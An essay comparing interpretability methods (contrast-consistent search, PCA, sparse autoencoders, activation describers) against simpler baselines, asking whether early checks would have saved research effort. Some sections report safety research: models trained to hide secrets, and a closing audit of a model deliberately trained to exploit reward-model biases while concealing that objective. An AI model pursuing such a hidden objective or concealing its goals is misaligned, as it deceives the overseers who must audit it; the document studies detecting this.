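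The individual terms were more informative than the total. All the best settings included variance and left out negative covariance, the term representing the logical idea behind CCS. Over all layers, negative covariance made the probes worse. The team had suspected that variance was useless because it had no principled connection with truth, but it turned out to be important. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. At the layer the team would normally have chosen, the other weights hardly mattered as long as variance was included. One weakness of the test is that the probes learned from activations at a position where the models had not been trained to behave like Alice or Bob.

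The project started from PCA, so a comparison with PCA could not have prevented it. Knowing why PCA worked seems to have encouraged the team to improve on it. The discouraging evidence came from the Alice and Bob test, which was not available in spring 2023. The team could have compared the terms earlier on ordinary question sets, but those don't test whether a probe still works when the model gives untruthful answers.

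Mallen and colleagues measured how much each probe closed the gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and one trained on correct labels. CCS and PCA both closed 54% of it, the difference in means 69%, and logistic regression on contrast pairs 75%. When they trained the two unsupervised methods, CCS and PCA, on all the examples, including Bob's, as the inventors had intended, PCA fell to 36% and CCS to 15%. A team with labels for easy questions would therefore have done better to use them than to refine CCS or PCA.

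### Other work on CCS, from 2023 to 2026

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang presented several improvements to CCS in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a machine learning workshop paper from July 2023. They implemented Burns and colleagues' proposal for working out, without labels, which side of the probe means "true". PCA also leaves this open, so their work on it is useful with either method. They also studied why CCS did badly on models that write text one word at a time, and replicated an improvement by Belrose and Mallen.

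Fry and colleagues proposed a different loss function for CCS in November 2023, six months after Emmons had described that part of the method as unnecessary for good performance. According to Schouten and Bloem (2025) in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Fry and colleagues argued that CCS trades off two angles: the angle between the probe's direction and the sum of each contrast pair's activations, and the angle between that direction and their difference.

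A group new to alignment research found a more practical problem while trying to replicate the original paper. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues always used questions for which "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. If most questions have the same answer, the normalisation step in CCS also removes much of the information about truth.

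Suppose true texts score 1 along the truth direction and false ones −1, and the right answer to nine questions out of ten is "No". The "Yes" texts then average −0.8 and the "No" texts 0.8. CCS subtracts each group's average from the scores in that group, which leaves the false "Yes" texts at −0.2 and the true "No" texts at 0.2. On those nine questions, the distance between the true and false texts shrinks from 2 to 0.4, so a little noise can reverse the answer. If all ten answers are "No", the distance is zero.

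In the group's experiments, CCS became considerably worse on film reviews once the split reached 20 to 80, and on a reasoning dataset at 10 to 90, though it was surprisingly robust on some datasets. They say this would matter when asking, for example, whether each of an AI's plans would be catastrophic for humanity, since the answer should nearly always be no. Varying the mix of questions would have revealed the problem with little effort, but comparing CCS with PCA would not have, because PCA uses the same subtraction and so, by their argument, has the same flaw.

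*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) next tried to fix the failure that Farquhar and colleagues had found when they added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts. The method averages the two halves of each contrast pair, sorts these averages into clusters, and normalises each cluster separately. An added word appears in both halves, so it affects their average and determines the cluster, while the effect of which half is true largely cancels out. Normalising within a cluster, unlike normalising the whole dataset, can therefore remove the pattern created by the added word and keep the one created by truth.

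On film reviews with random words added, the repair raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of PCA from 0.51 to 0.81. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. Laurito and colleagues ran PCA, the simple method, alongside the more complex CCS throughout, and PCA improved more with the repair. They say the repair does not separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing. They also tested three models on the topic dataset and failed to reproduce Farquhar and colleagues' result, getting high accuracy with or without the repair.

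### Where PCA was not enough

Schouten and Bloem, who had already used CCS with two colleagues in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), returned to its loss function in November 2025. In one experiment, they removed each half of the loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well, it averaged about 96% accuracy with the full loss, 94% without the consistency loss, and 65% without the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues could have run the same experiment in 2022, and it would have challenged the usual explanation of CCS more directly than a comparison with PCA.

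According to Schouten and Bloem, a direction along which nothing varies is trivially consistent, because every text scores close to zero. The confidence loss steers CCS away from such directions and towards those with high variance, which PCA also finds. Schouten and Bloem wanted to find directions that are consistent relative to how much they vary. One version of their method does this by keeping only the term −2E[XY] from the formula for PCA on differences. Like VINC-S, this version needs a single eigenvector calculation and no random starting weights.

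Its accuracy was close to that of CCS wherever CCS was reliable. PCA also did well when the activations came from the answer word. At the full stop after the answer, however, it failed on three of the nine datasets:

| Accuracy at the full stop (%) | CCS (median run) | PCA on differences | Schouten and Bloem's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Cities | 98 | 51 | 99 |
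| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 93 |

The activations did contain the information. The second principal component was over 90% accurate for the cities and the reviews, and the fourth was for the number comparisons. Truth was not in the first component because something else varied more. Emmons had suggested looking at several components, which might have turned up the right one, but it would be hard to identify without labels. The claim that PCA does nearly as well as CCS therefore depends on where in the text one reads the activations, and it failed on these three datasets.

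These results also don't fit well with EleutherAI's, because VINC-S did better without the term that Schouten and Bloem kept. The two tests differ a good deal, since one measures accuracy on familiar data at a single layer and the other measures transfer to untruthful contexts over all layers. Still, the two papers together don't show that one term is generally the right one.

Researchers can also use the eigenvector method to diagnose bad data. Each eigenvalue indicates how strongly a direction distinguishes the two halves of the pairs, so several large values suggest that the pairs differ in more than one respect. This happened with COPA, a dataset of questions about likely causes and effects. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", for example, the options are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The strongest direction tracked whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant,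 and the second strongest predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

That finding is relevant to *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026), which uses CCS as a measuring tool and explicitly does not aim to build a better probe. The paper trains CCS probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 language models, then computes two new scores for how consistently a model treats opposite claims. As a control, it replaces "not" with the meaningless "ttt" to test whether the probe depends on that word. But harmful and safe statements usually differ in tone as well as truth, so a probe could separate them without detecting anything like belief, and replacing CCS with PCA would not help with this.

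### Wasted effort or useful by-products?

The table below asks of each project whether someone who accepted the PCA result would still have had a reason to do it.

| Date | Work | Main comparison | Would there still be a reason to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 to May 2024 | VINC-S, EleutherAI | PCA and difference in means | Yes, it started from PCA |
| July 2023 | Bashkansky and colleagues | CCS | Partly, since PCA has the same sign problem |
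| November 2023 | Fry and colleagues | The original CCS loss | Not if the aim was a more accurate probe |
| 2023 or later | *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance* | CCS on balanced data | Yes, PCA shares the flaw |
| 2023 | Mallen and colleagues | Seven probes, including CCS and PCA | Yes |
| July 2024 | Laurito and colleagues | CCS, PCA and logistic regression | Yes, PCA needs the repair too |
| November 2025 | Schouten and Bloem | CCS and PCA | Yes, and it found cases where PCA fails |
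| 2026 | Sadiekh and colleagues | Other models and meaningless negations | Yes, with either probe |

Most of this work concerned problems that CCS and PCA share, and the VINC-S and Cluster-Norm researchers had plainly noticed the PCA result. A harsh reader could still say that the field spent three years on a method whose distinctive part was already known to add little. That criticism fits Fry and colleagues' loss function fairly well, and some of the 2023 workshop paper, but it describes the rest poorly.

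On a kinder reading, the tools and understanding that came out of the work justified the effort. The Alice and Bob models are the best example, because researchers can use them to test any method for eliciting a model's latent knowledge. But that problem was older than CCS, and someone might well have built such a test set without it. Several of the other by-products do less to justify the effort. A fix for contrast-pair methods or a warning about unbalanced questions is useful mostly to people who still use contrast pairs, and fewer people would have needed either if the field had moved on in 2023.

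In a later comment on Emmons (2023), *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, a reader names this post, which presented the PCA result, as the main one that made them less excited about CCS. They had hoped that researchers could find truth by writing its logical properties into a loss function, and recall that "the loss function had some mystique". They also mention the separate criticism that CCS may not track truth at all, and say they are unsure what to make of the similarity between PCA and the CCS loss.

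The comment is good evidence that the argument lowered one reader's expectations. It does not mention a project that the reader dropped or would otherwise have started, so it does not show that the post saved any effort. Readers who ignored the argument had little reason to comment, and the list of later papers would not show whether anyone chose a different topic because of the argument.

No known public record shows how many hours or staff any of these projects took. VINC-S had nine authors and appeared about a year after the work began, but some of them may have spent a few afternoons on it and others several months. Grant records are not much more precise. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $48,000 for one researcher to spend six months on "Alignment and ML Interpretability", which could mean work on CCS, PCA or neither.

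## Sparse autoencoders: a team's own account of lost time

Effort is better documented for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has written about the time it spent on them. In March 2025 the team published a comparison in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, and said it would put less work into SAEs. That December it wrote that it had approached the research badly and learned more slowly than it needed to.

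### What a sparse autoencoder does

Individual activations in a language model are hard to interpret because each usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents more concepts than it has activations. Each concept would have its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts would be active at once.

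An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero and none is negative. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry by a learned direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂. In the traditional design, training makes this sum as small as possible:

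‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers call each entry, together with its direction, a latent.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and an SAE has learned the directions (1, 0) for questions, (0, 1) for French and (0.6, 0.8) for violence. The SAE could rebuild the activations (1.2, 1.6) from 1.2 units of "questions" and 1.6 of "French", or from 2 units of "violence" alone. Both reconstructions are exact, but the units add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so training favours the second. A real SAE has tens of thousands of latents or more. Training needs no labels. Researchers find out afterwards what a latent stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

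The DeepMind team expected sparse SAE probes to do no better than ordinary linear probes on familiar data, but thought they might do better on out-of-distribution data. An ordinary linear probe on a medium-sized model has several thousand weights, enough to fit many weak correlations that hold only in its training data. A sparse probe uses only a few latents. If those latents match the concepts the model uses, a sparse probe for harmful requests should rely on something like danger or violence rather than on those correlations.

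### Looking for harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team tested this with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to detect harmful user requests, whether or not the model complied. The training data mixed harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are text designed to stop a model from refusing. It made other harmful requests harmless by changing what they asked, for example to how many words the request contained.

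There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution ones. The second set came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and different harmless rewordings, such as asking the model to repeat the request in capitals.

An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

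The team then tried to improve the SAEs, which had done worse than the probes. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection the team had released earlier, and had been trained on general text instead of the model's chat replies. To test whether this caused the gap, the team trained new SAEs on chat data, fine-tuned the old ones, reset some latents to make room for new concepts, and added the probes' prompts to the training data. All the versions trained on chat replies did about equally well, and fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

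An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations, which was part of the trouble. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, it scored about 0.001 lower on the training data but 0.048 lower out of distribution. A check on the training data alone would have missed nearly all of this loss.

After this comparison, the team cut back its basic research on SAEs and turned to other topics, including models that reason at length before answering. The record on CCS shows no similar change of course. Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own", and also cited other groups' negative results on probing, on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and on steering.

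### The same comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of those groups (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They trained five ordinary methods on the activations of the base version of Gemma 2 9B.

They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would help a practitioner who tries every method, picks the one with the best score on a validation set, and uses it on the test set. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other.

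When many of the labels were wrong, Kantamneni and colleagues could not use the validation set to choose a method, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe still had no advantage. On eight out-of-distribution test sets, logistic regression generally did better.

In one of the failures, an SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. The latent was easy to interpret, but it represented something narrower than the concept.

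The two studies agree, but they aren't independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored both, and the main experiments in both used Gemma Scope. But Kantamneni and colleagues also replicated their core results on a Llama model with SAEs from a different collection.

### "Significant tactical errors"

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says it spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would give a readable representation of any activation. *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, had set off much of the interest in SAEs. The team doesn't think it learned much in the six months after that paper about whether its hope was realistic. It now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" and progressed much more slowly than it could have.

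The team attributes this to its choice of metric. It had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. It found designs that scored better, but nobody could say how much an improvement mattered or how much error was acceptable. The team says it learned far more from tasks with a practical result, such as the probing experiments.

This is better evidence about effort than anything available for CCS, because the people who did the work wrote it and were criticising themselves. But they wrote it a year or more after most of the events, when they knew how the comparisons had come out, and in an essay recommending the way of working they say they had lacked. They give no hours, staff numbers or computing bills. The six months are calendar time in which they learned little about one question. They also established in that period that SAEs still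 worked on much larger models, so the time wasn't all lost.

The episode supports advice to pick a practical task early more directly than it supports advice to try the simple method first. A team can't check whether a simple method already does a task until it has chosen the task, so a researcher in early 2024 could have kept improving reconstruction scores without breaking the simple-first norm. The DeepMind team's delay was in choosing a task on which SAEs could be outperformed. Once it had settled on detecting harmful intent, it ran the linear probe as part of the same project.

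Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that the newer ones were only slightly better at probing, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier comparison using the first design would therefore probably have given much the same answer.

Comparing SAEs with simpler methods would not have taken much computing either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, though on a smaller Gemma model. The comparison would also have required the labelled data and a fair set of baselines.

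It is less clear whether the team would have acted on the result. Smith and colleagues point out that it is extremely difficult to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from a fixable one. In early 2024 the method was only months old, so if SAEs had done worse than a linear probe, researchers could easily have blamed the method's immaturity. Even in 2025 the team wanted several negative results before it changed direction.

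### A two-week check with the wrong answer

Before their paper, Kantamneni and Engels had run a shorter version of the same comparison. They did it in a two-week research sprint under Nanda at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. They gathered more than 60 datasets, compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, and published a post about the results under the title *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*

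SAE probes won 27% of the comparisons overall, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, the probes could win on more than 40% of the datasets. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. They later put a notice at the top of the post saying their results had become "substantially more negative" and that SAE probes were not a useful addition.

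The team had included baselines. In the main comparison, it even gave the ordinary methods an unfair advantage by using the test answers to choose the best of the five for each task. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes three times when SAEs looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

The first reversal concerned very noisy datasets, where SAE probes had seemed to do better. Kantamneni and Engels had been comparing the best test scores, which a practitioner would not have. When they chose between the methods by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably pick the better one, so they think the earlier better results were probably luck.

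They had also believed that only SAE probes could reveal certain faults in a dataset. Nanda suggested running an ordinary logistic regression probe over a large collection of general text and looking at which words it responded to most. To their surprise, this revealed the faults too.

The third case involved where in the text a probe reads the activations. SAE probes that read only the last token (a word or piece of a word) beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and Engels let the SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%. But the baselines were still reading only the last token, so the researchers built a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token. They then allowed both methods to use either one token or all of them, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

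Much of the apparent advantage had come from improving only one side of the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in an earlier Anthropic study that slightly favoured SAE probes. The baseline in that study did use the whole text, but it took the highest value of each raw activation, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. They conclude that researchers should put "equivalent effort" into optimising baselines.

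Kantamneni and Engels write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and people who want a method to win tend to stop improving its rivals too soon. A simple check can therefore be quick to run and still need a lot of work before it is convincing. To save as much time as it takes, a three-day check has to prevent a 120-day project about once in forty attempts, a two-week check about once in nine, and a two-month check once in two. Kantamneni and Engels don't say how many days the full study took, but the paper came out a few months after the first post. The two-week version was also wrong in a way that would have led anyone who acted on it to put more work into SAE probes.

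How much work a check needs depends on the decision it has to support. Someone who only wants to detect harmful requests can stop once a linear probe scores 0.999 on a demanding test, without finding out how well a better SAE might have done. A team deciding whether to give up a line of research needs that comparison, so it has to make a serious attempt with both methods.

### What SAEs were good at

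SAEs helped the linear probe achieve its near-perfect score. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that the harmful requests were all instructions, while the harmless dataset included questions. They used SAEs to find several such differences in formatting and removed them before the final comparison. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned to detect punctuation and transferred less well. They aren't sure they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone.

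Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. They also came to doubt the labels in CoLA, a widely used grammar dataset, because of a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences. They had three language models judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority vote differed from the official label on 25% of them.

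Logistic regression could expose both faults, but Kantamneni and Engels found the work considerably easier with SAEs. Other people had already built the SAEs, and a public website, Neuronpedia, offered descriptions of their latents, so the more complicated method was quicker here.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind also credit SAEs with discoveries that nobody was looking for. One was that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. SAEs also helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model in an auditing exercise. The team considers SAEs powerful for this kind of open-ended discovery, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. The team thought the field had over-invested in SAEs, but kept them as one tool among several.

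Some readers objected that probing was the wrong test. One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse on this test. A concept such as logical entailment could consist of many small features, while a sparse probe may use only a few. The model also might not represent the concept clearly at the layer tested. Nanda replied that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovery, but still disappointed those who had hoped for broader uses.

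Smith and colleagues were also no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution. If it shouldn't, the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs can provide a readable representation of any activation, as the team had originally hoped. Cutting back on SAEs could then turn out to be partly a mistake, although the team based that decision on more than this one test.

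### Evidence from 2026

Later work supports the team's complaint about its old metric. In a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of SAE on them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which looks respectable. But three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, a shortfall that a team could not have detected from the reconstruction score alone.

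They also compared SAEs fully trained on real activations with partly random versions. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The partly random versions nearly matched the fully trained SAEs on how interpretable the latents were (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). They did about equally well on editing facts inside the model (0.73 against 0.72).

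The closest matches mostly came from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction can combine 0.8 parts of its starting point with 0.6 parts of a useful feature at right angles to it and still obey the limit. Its similarity to that feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely random decoder directions, the score for editing facts was only 0.57 to 0.62.

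The probing result is more solid. At one setting, completely random directions tied with trained ones at 0.70, presumably because some of the SAE's 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

This check took much less work than building a strong baseline. Each run takes 12 hours, so training one SAE and its three partly random counterparts takes about two days on a single processor. Roger had used the same idea on CCS in 2023, when he measured the accuracy of untrained probes. The SAE version came out more than two years after *Towards Monosemanticity*, too late to affect the DeepMind team's work in 2024.

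Other results from 2026 are more favourable to SAEs or to the ideas behind them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that linear probes can also fail out of distribution when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. In a toy example, the training data paired concept A with B and B with C, but never A with C. SAEs failed on the missing pair even when trained on the right answers. Sparse coding, an older technique that computes the best few dictionary entries separately for each input, succeeded. The paper therefore argues against abandoning sparse coding for linear probes. A toy example is weak evidence, but it suggests that the problem with SAEs may be the encoder rather than the idea of a sparse dictionary.

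*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tests whether SAE latents help to match formal mathematics in Lean 4 with its counterpart in another proof language, and runs similar tests on program code. It compares the SAE method with two simpler methods, one using the raw activations and the other comparing the text itself. The SAE method wins outright on part of this comparison. The table shows how far it scored above or below each simpler method.

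| Matching task | Items | Against raw activations | Against text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 483 | +0.034 | +0.152 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 482 | +0.141 | +0.172 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 317 | +0.303 | +0.166 |
| Java code | 3,918 | +0.007 | −0.015 |
| Python code | 3,853 | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| C++ code | 3,895 | −0.058 | −0.067 |

On the proofs, SAEs beat both simpler methods, in two cases beating raw activations by a wide margin. On code, SAEs did about as well as raw activations, except on C++, where they did clearly worse, and the text comparison beat them in all seven programming languages tested. A team that ran the simple check on code first and then dropped SAEs for proofs as well would have abandoned the method that worked best on proofs.

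## Reading a model's internals when its text would do

The linear probes that beat sparse autoencoders still read a model's activations. A simpler check is to give the same task to a system that uses only text. In 2025, researchers ran this check on methods that describe activations in words and on the tools that auditors had used to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

### Describing activations in words

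Since 2024, several groups have used one language model (here called the describer) to describe the activations of another (the target) in words. The two usually start as copies of the same model. Researchers run a text through the target and save the activations from one of its layers. They then give the describer a prompt containing a placeholder and a question, and insert the saved activations at the placeholder. The describer answers as if the placeholder were a word with the content of those activations.

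Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from early 2024, use a language model to describe activations, with no extra training. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT), from December 2024, trains the describing model on LatentQA, a dataset of questions and answers about activations. This approach is attractive because a researcher can ask any question, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples for each new property.

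The describer's answer may come from facts it learned in its own training instead of from the target's activations. Suppose the target reads a text about the United States and the researcher asks the describer which currency the country uses. If the describer answers "dollar", it may have read this from the activations, or it may have read only the country's name, which the researcher already has, and supplied the currency itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether describers provide privileged information, which it defines as information that is accessible from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

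In the first control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. In the second, they trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction alone. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B on six kinds of fact that earlier papers had used to evaluate describers.

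| Question | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
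| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes lost even though the scoring favoured it: it produces one answer for each layer of the describer and is marked correct if any of them is right. LIT tied on average. It did significantly better on the athletes, but that may be partly because LIT learns to answer in a few words, while an ordinary model can run past the 20 tokens that the scoring allows. On a second model, Ministral, the text-only control averaged 0.68 and LIT averaged 0.61.

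LIT could tie on these questions whether or not it used the target's knowledge, so Li and colleagues wrote biographies of fictional people and trained the target on them. The describer never saw the biographies, and the test prompts gave only a name. When the invented details matched what a name suggests, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only control. When they shuffled the details among the people, LIT fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up details, every method scored zero on every question.

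Those zeros are less conclusive than they look, because the facts may hardly be present in the activations. On a larger version of the made-up data, with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe averaged only about 25% accuracy. The reverse experiment is more damaging. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the describer but not to the target, so a faithful describer should have scored zero. LIT gave the made-up answers 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and it can't have got them from the target.

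### Do newer systems include the control?

The first large reply came three months later. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million examples, including a task of predicting the words before or after a given activation. They called the results activation oracles. To insert the target's activations v, they add them to the placeholder's own activations h after rescaling them to the same length:

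h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h has length 5 and v is (30, 40), which has length 50, the oracle receives h plus (3, 4). This rescaling lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes.

Karvonen and colleagues addressed the worry about recovered text, known as text inversion, by testing mainly on information that the text does not contain. On their own version of the shuffled biographies, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained describer to 14% for the oracles on open models, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. In tests on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of three kinds of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best method that doesn't use internals, which was usually just having the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...". Karvonen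 and colleagues acknowledge that simple prompting detects a model's factual mistakes well enough that an oracle may not be worth the effort for that task.

The oracles did much worse against the text-only control when other researchers applied it to everyday tasks. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) looked at about 2,300 points where a reasoning model was about to backtrack, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. On topics that Chinese models censor, an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. The oracle sometimes revealed more when they gave it no activations, apparently because its training had loosened the censorship.

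In another of their tests, the target solved problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, and the oracle read activations over phrases that were identical in both versions. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite for a different kind of describer. When three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to conceal something different, processed identical text, the describer produced three different descriptions, which text inversion can't explain. The results may differ because a secret instilled by fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace than a brief doubt about a missing fact.

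By mid-2026 the control had begun to influence how researchers build describers as well as how they judge them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, thought LatentQA was encouraging text inversion. They replaced it with questions about what a model writes next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. On one task about changes of mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given a single token's activations and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary model given the full text. Still, they say that in many settings reading the model's written reasoning can give the same insight.

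Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use a different training task. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, concede that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all five of their main evaluations. They use those evaluations to compare versions of their own system, not to show that it beats reading the text. A later paper, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes a comparison with reading the text. It asks Qwen3-8B about attributes such as a writer's native language in 32 phrasings, once from the document and once from the descriptions.

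Most of the newer work includes some form of the control, though not for every task. There is a reasonable argument that the control can be too strict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their system to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. A reader of the whole transcript might spot clues that the model never put together, and asking the model directly relies on its honesty. Showing that a good reader could have guessed something doesn't establish that the model was representing it at a particular moment. But this argument only holds if the system describing the activations reports what was there rather than guessing too, and these systems make false claims about their input at a substantial rate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is stricter. Under its definitions, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript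 only when the relevant information is absent from the input, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning.

### An audit that a search could have solved

In the second case, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged other researchers to find it. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

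Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three found the objective, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The fourth, which had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, failed.

SAEs helped because an auditor who finds a latent related to reward models can follow it to the invented documents that activate it. But a person with the training data could also look for such documents directly with semantic search, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query even when the wording differs. Marks and colleagues tried this in a follow-up study, after the blind part was over, and found it was a good baseline.

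Samuel Marks, the paper's first author and a co-author of Marks and Tegmark, later drew two lessons from strong baselines like this one. The first is that the task was less impressive than it had seemed, so success on it is weaker evidence that SAEs in particular are useful. The second is that interpretability beats simpler approaches on fewer tasks than he had thought. He took the semantic search result almost entirely as an example of the second, because it showed that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than the team had realised. This is a considerable concession, since his own paper had presented the audit as a success, and it applies to interpretability generally, not only SAEs.

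According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues later found that AI agents could solve the audit with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. This raised the possibility that the SAE was acting as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the audit with agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and trained both their SAE and their autoencoder only on generic text. SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. When the agents could search only the first-stage data, they did well with search alone, and the autoencoder was almost a distraction. They did worse when they could also search the second-stage data, because they expected the fault to be there and mostly searched in the wrong place. The autoencoder improved their results in that condition.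 It also let some agents find the cause when they had no training data to search.

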